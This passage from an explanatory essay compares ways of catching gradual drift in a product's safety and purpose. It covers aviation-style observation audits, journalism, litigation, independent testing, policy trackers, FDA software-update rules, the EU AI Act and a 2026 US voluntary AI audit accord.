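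The audits can also help identify causes. *Drawing the Line* (Darby, 2012) reports that IranAir carried out its first audit in 2009, and that a quality expert at the airline attributed many of the errors to inefficient training. According to figures published by the Flight Safety Foundation, the most frequent technical errors involved cross-verification, in which crew members check each other's actions to catch mistakes. However, crews cross-check many times on each flight, so a high count does not mean that they usually skipped it.

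LOSA is good at finding practical drift. The evidence that it makes flying safer is weaker, because airlines that volunteer for it may already be more careful.

AI companies also study ordinary use, as OpenAI did when it looked for signs of psychosis in a sample of conversations. Such studies show what the product does, but not how people carry out their checks, as LOSA does. OpenAI's account of its launch process after the GPT-4o update describes tests, expert trials and A/B tests, but doesn't mention anyone observing the reviews.

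An AI company could send a colleague from another team to ordinary launch reviews to record which checks people shorten, waive or overrule. If people skipped a required check in 10 percent of reviews, an observer at 40 randomly chosen reviews would have a 98.5 percent chance of seeing them skip it at least once. The observer would need to work under the same rules as observers in aviation, because otherwise people would do the check properly whenever the observer was present.

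### What outsiders have caught

Journalists have revealed several targets and weights that companies did not publish, including naviHealth's 1 percent limit on nursing-home stays, the weight Facebook gave to angry reactions, and OpenAI's goal of 5 percent more daily users. These disclosures can show what a company was actually trying to achieve, which no product test can do.

But journalists usually report problems late. STAT's first article on nH Predict appeared almost three years after UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. Reporters also see only what their sources give them, and an unhappy employee is more likely to pass on a damaging memo than a reassuring one.

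Courts can order a company to hand over documents that support either side, as in the Lokken case, but the process is slow and plaintiffs need a legal claim, such as breach of contract. US consumer law also allows the Federal Trade Commission to act against deceptive claims about a product, which can include broken promises. A purpose as vague as "empowering people" would be very hard for plaintiffs or the FTC to enforce.

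Researchers can test a product on their own, but they can misread the results. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that had only become more inclined to answer "no" would seem to have lost its ability. Chen and colleagues then added numbers that were not prime. On the revised test, accuracy fell from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in June, which showed that the model had changed but that the first test had greatly exaggerated the decline. The researchers could compare the two versions only because OpenAI still offered developers the March one.

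Other groups record what companies say. Open Terms Archive saves successive versions of online services' terms, and The Midas Project, an American nonprofit, watches the policies of AI companies. Such records have caught several changes that companies did not announce prominently:

- In January 2024, The Intercept reported that OpenAI had removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules, and it continued to forbid using its products to develop weapons.
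- In March 2025, The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website a list of voluntary commitments made under the Biden administration. Anthropic said that it still stood by them.
- OpenAI's tax filings used to describe its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The filing for 2024 leaves out both the word "safely" and the part about financial return.

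People need to read these edits carefully. In the last example, the shorter mission statement closely resembles OpenAI's 2018 charter, so the new wording does not prove that the company changed its goals in 2024.

Trackers also record only official goals, which can stay the same while the product changes. Someone could have tracked naviHealth's description of its tool as "a guide" for years without learning about the targets. A tracker is most useful for keeping a dated copy of the original promise, which the company can't quietly rewrite.

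### FDA rules for software updates

The FDA's rules for medical devices directly address the problem of small changes. A manufacturer needs a new clearance for an updated device only if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change in the device's intended use. In its 2017 guidance on software changes, the FDA tells manufacturers to compare the updated device with the version it last cleared and to consider all the changes since then together.

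Suppose a program detects 90 percent of tumours when the FDA clears it, and each of 40 updates lowers that figure by 0.2 percentage points. Together, the updates would lower it by 8 points, and the manufacturer would probably need a new clearance long before the last one.

The rule has two weaknesses. The manufacturer decides whether the total change is significant and keeps the reasoning in its own files, so the FDA may never see a wrong decision. Each new clearance also sets a new baseline, so predicate creep can continue even if everyone follows the rule.

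The FDA can also approve a plan for future updates in advance. The manufacturer can then change the algorithm without another application, as long as it stays within the plan (Santra, Kukreja and colleagues, 2024, *Navigating regulatory and policy challenges for AI enabled combination devices*). Almarie and colleagues found such plans in 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. How well a plan prevents drift depends on how the manufacturer words its limits. For example, if each update may lower the share of tumours the program finds by up to one percentage point, the losses can add up over many updates unless the plan also sets a fixed minimum, such as 88 percent.

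Because the FDA's rule covers intended use, it applies to some changes of purpose as well as to safety faults, though its effect in practice is less certain. Almarie and colleagues cite a review which found that nearly a fifth of AI devices marketed in the United States were advertised with capabilities outside their cleared uses. Some companies may have exaggerated without changing the device, but in either case the product on sale no longer matched the purpose the FDA had reviewed.

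### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Their providers must carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how each system performs throughout its life and checking that it still meets the Act's requirements. This monitoring can detect a slow decline because the requirements stay the same while the product changes, but those requirements mainly concern health, safety and people's rights.

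A second concept, substantial modification, covers purpose more directly. It means a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider must then have the system reassessed or, where the Act allows, reassess it itself.

The Act also defines the intended purpose to include the uses described in the instructions, in sales and promotional material, and in the technical documentation. This helps determine which document counts, and a company can't easily escape a specific promise by pointing to a vague mission statement.

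Customers can also displace a product's purpose without changing the software, and they can become responsible when they do. For example, an employer that buys a general chatbot to draft job advertisements and then uses it to reject applicants can take on the duties of a provider.

The definition of substantial modification refers to a single change, so it is less clear than the FDA's guidance on how to treat a series of changes that are each too small to qualify. A general chatbot used for conversation also usually falls outside the high-risk category, so nobody would have to reassess it if it became more flattering or carried more advertising. The rules for high-risk systems are too new for anyone to know how well they catch gradual changes.

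### Outside auditors in the United States

In September 2026, the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they promised to set up internal safety teams and bring in outside auditors before the year ended, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. A committee of each company's board will aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review whether the company has kept to the accord.

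Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the commitments also do not specify what qualifications auditors need, what makes them independent, or how they should handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or it could agree to a narrow scope that leaves out the main risks. Customers might then mistake a favourable report for a general endorsement. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements.

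As described so far, the audits concern safety. The planned controls are meant to monitor whether models behave as intended in critical areas and to stop them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the aim more broadly as giving people confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend." Even this broader test could miss a change of purpose, because a product still works as intended if the company's intentions have changed along with it. To detect the change, an auditor would have to compare the product with what the company intended at launch.

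| Rule | Standard of comparison | Does it reach a change of purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on software changes | The version the FDA last cleared | Yes, if the intended use changes substantially |
| EU post-market monitoring | The AI Act's requirements | Only if the change also breaks a requirement |
| EU substantial modification | The system as originally assessed | Yes, for high-risk systems |
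| Auditors under the US accord | Safety controls that each company sets | Not as described so far |

### When reviews become paperwork

Each of these practices can turn into a routine that people complete without thinking. *Rasmussen and practical drift* describes "checklist safety," where a company does only what the regulator requires. It also explains that procedures become too long because companies add a check after each incident, often without telling staff why. A company that adopted every practice described here could end up with the kind of rules that Snook's units ignored. A purpose review could suffer goal displacement if managers judged it by whether the team finished the report on time.

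This is a good reason to hold few reviews and to use each one to make a real decision. It is a weaker reason to hold none, because the measures left in their place are also open to displacement, and nobody would be responsible for noticing it.

A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally giving them a proposal that plainly fails the product's purpose, without telling them it is a test. If they approve it, the company should stop it before launch. Reviewers who caught such proposals only half the time would have about a 3 percent chance of catching five in a row. Five straight catches would be fairly good evidence that the review works better than that, at least for failures as obvious as the planted ones.

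Even a careless review is of some use if it produces a dated record of what the product was for, what changed and who approved it. The Lokken plaintiffs could rely on what the insurer had written in its plan documents about its own decisions, whether or not anyone there had thought much about the wording.
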